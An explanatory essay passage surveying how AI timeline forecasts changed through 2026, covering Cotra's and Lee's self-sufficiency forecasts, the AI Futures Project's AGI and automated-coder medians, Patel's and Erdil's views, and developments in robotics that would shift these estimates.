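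By 2022 Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, mainly because she had come to think a less capable AI would be enough. She had been imagining an AI that could do nearly all scientific work, but now thought that automating most AI research would suffice. If people would need ten years to get from there to an AI scientist, and AI made the field ten times as fast, it would take only one year. In 2022 she put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 35%. In 2026 she put the chance of self-sufficiency, a much more demanding milestone, by the same year at more than 50%.

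### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have kept an unusually full record of how their forecasts have changed. The table shows their median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The figures in the last row come from subtracting a year and a half, the amount by which both say their medians moved.

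| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (first half for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo made his biggest changes before the period the table covers. His forecasts implied a median of around 2070 in 2018 and around 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 his median was roughly 2030. Lifland moved his date earlier in 2022 because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and again in late 2024 after seeing early results from his own model. In 2025 both moved their dates later. Lifland and a colleague persuaded Kokotajlo with an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, and he later noted that events were running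 somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland changed his date after correcting errors in his model.

The two men's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart by January 2026. They spent much of that time working together, so their convergence is weaker evidence than it would be if they were strangers.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), published in April, explained why the dates had moved earlier again. Both forecasters had a separate median for an automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The medians changed because of a new version of METR's measure, results from newer models and a shorter estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of what an automated coder would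 need to do, from three-year to one-year tasks at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. Suppose an AI can do one-hour tasks with 80% reliability today and a working year is 2,000 hours. Getting to three-year tasks takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate of one every 5.5 months. At Kokotajlo's new rate of one every 4 months it takes 50 months, and lowering the requirement to one year brings it down to 44. The faster trend therefore saves about three times as much as the lower requirement. (The project's full model also allows the trend itself to speed up.)

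By August the AI Futures Project had added two other ways to date the automated coder, one based on AI revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the second, AI now makes programmers *u* times as fast, so the extra speed is *u* − 1. If that extra speed doubles every *d* months and an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of *U*, the wait is *d* × log<sub>2</sub>((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speedup of 20 for an automated coder, which give a wait of 21 months, or a date of about spring 2028. With his lower bound of 1.04 for the present speedup, the wait would be 44 months.

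All three methods gave similar dates, so Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. The project also estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. In November, the project's next update forecast that AI that could replace human AI researchers, an even harder milestone, would arrive in 2027.

A reader of the August update objected that no matter how much AI speeds people up, that doesn't show it could work without them. The same objection applies to using this measure as a guide to self-sufficiency.

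The forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, so Lifland adjusts for this by judgment and assumes that AI would improve faster after the automated coder arrives than the model predicts. Binder's growth model starts much later, so neither model covers the years in which AI would have to learn to mine, build and repair.

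### Where opinion stood in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sharply shortened his forecasts between 2025 and late 2026. On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, he gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had watched AI improve in areas where a computer can check the answers, and concluded that it would improve similarly at AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic were part of his case.

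In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, about 15 years sooner than the title of the 2025 episode suggests, though that title may refer to a slightly different milestone. He predicted that in 2027 robots would be able to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Robots can already fold laundry, so the prediction depends on whether they get faster.

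The table shows which of these forecasts include physical work.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Physical work included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces AI researchers | 2027 | No |
| Patel, November 2026 | Matches top experts in every field | By 2030 | No |
| Cotra, January and June 2026 | Self-sufficiency | By 2036, more likely than not | Yes |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Probably |
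| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 | Yes, if feasible, used or not |
| Lee, June 2026 | Self-sufficiency | About 2076 | Yes |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 | Yes, if feasible, used or not |

Erdil's forecast of full automation may be the closest thing to a third forecast of self-sufficiency, if full automation includes mines and power lines. Its date is much closer to Cotra's than to Lee's. The forecasts for cognitive work are all earlier, but they don't contradict Lee's forecast, which is late mostly because of robots.

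### What would change their minds

Waiting to see who is right would be slow. Someone who gives Cotra's and Lee's forecasts equal weight today should be about 90% confident that Cotra's was better if self-sufficient AI exists by 2036. If it doesn't, they should be only about 65% confident in Lee's, because Cotra also gives that outcome almost an even chance.

Forecasting questions with earlier deadlines could help. Denain and Rivière released a series of them on the future of robotics with Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts. A question about self-sufficiency itself would be hard to settle, because self-sufficiency is defined by what would happen if everyone died. Organizers could have a panel of experts judge the answer, or they could ask about something countable, such as how many people still work in a group of fabs and power stations.

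In their June conversation, Cotra and Lee named developments over the next two to three years that would move their forecasts.

| What to watch | Effect on Cotra's forecast | Effect on Lee's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robot control | Later for the robot route if it stagnates | Sooner if robots gain abilities faster than he expects |
| Robot hands | Depends on whether better ones need research or only money | Matters less if robots are cheap and reliable |
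| Number, cost and repairability of humanoids | Wants to track the number made | Sooner if they improve faster than he expects |
| Share of the supply chain that machines run | Later if it doesn't grow | Little change if few of the machines are humanoids |

Cotra wants to know whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, engineers already know how to make one, and mass production might lower the price. If no amount of money would buy one, engineers still have something to discover, and a production trend can't show how long that will take.

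Lee thinks that if humanoids keep replacing a growing share of workers, they could replace all of them within a decade or so. His median is 50 years, so he must expect most of that time to pass before such a trend begins.

These signs would not help much in predicting Cotra's other route, which relies on tiny self-copying machines. That route could succeed even if robot hands never improved, and it would not show up in sales figures beforehand.
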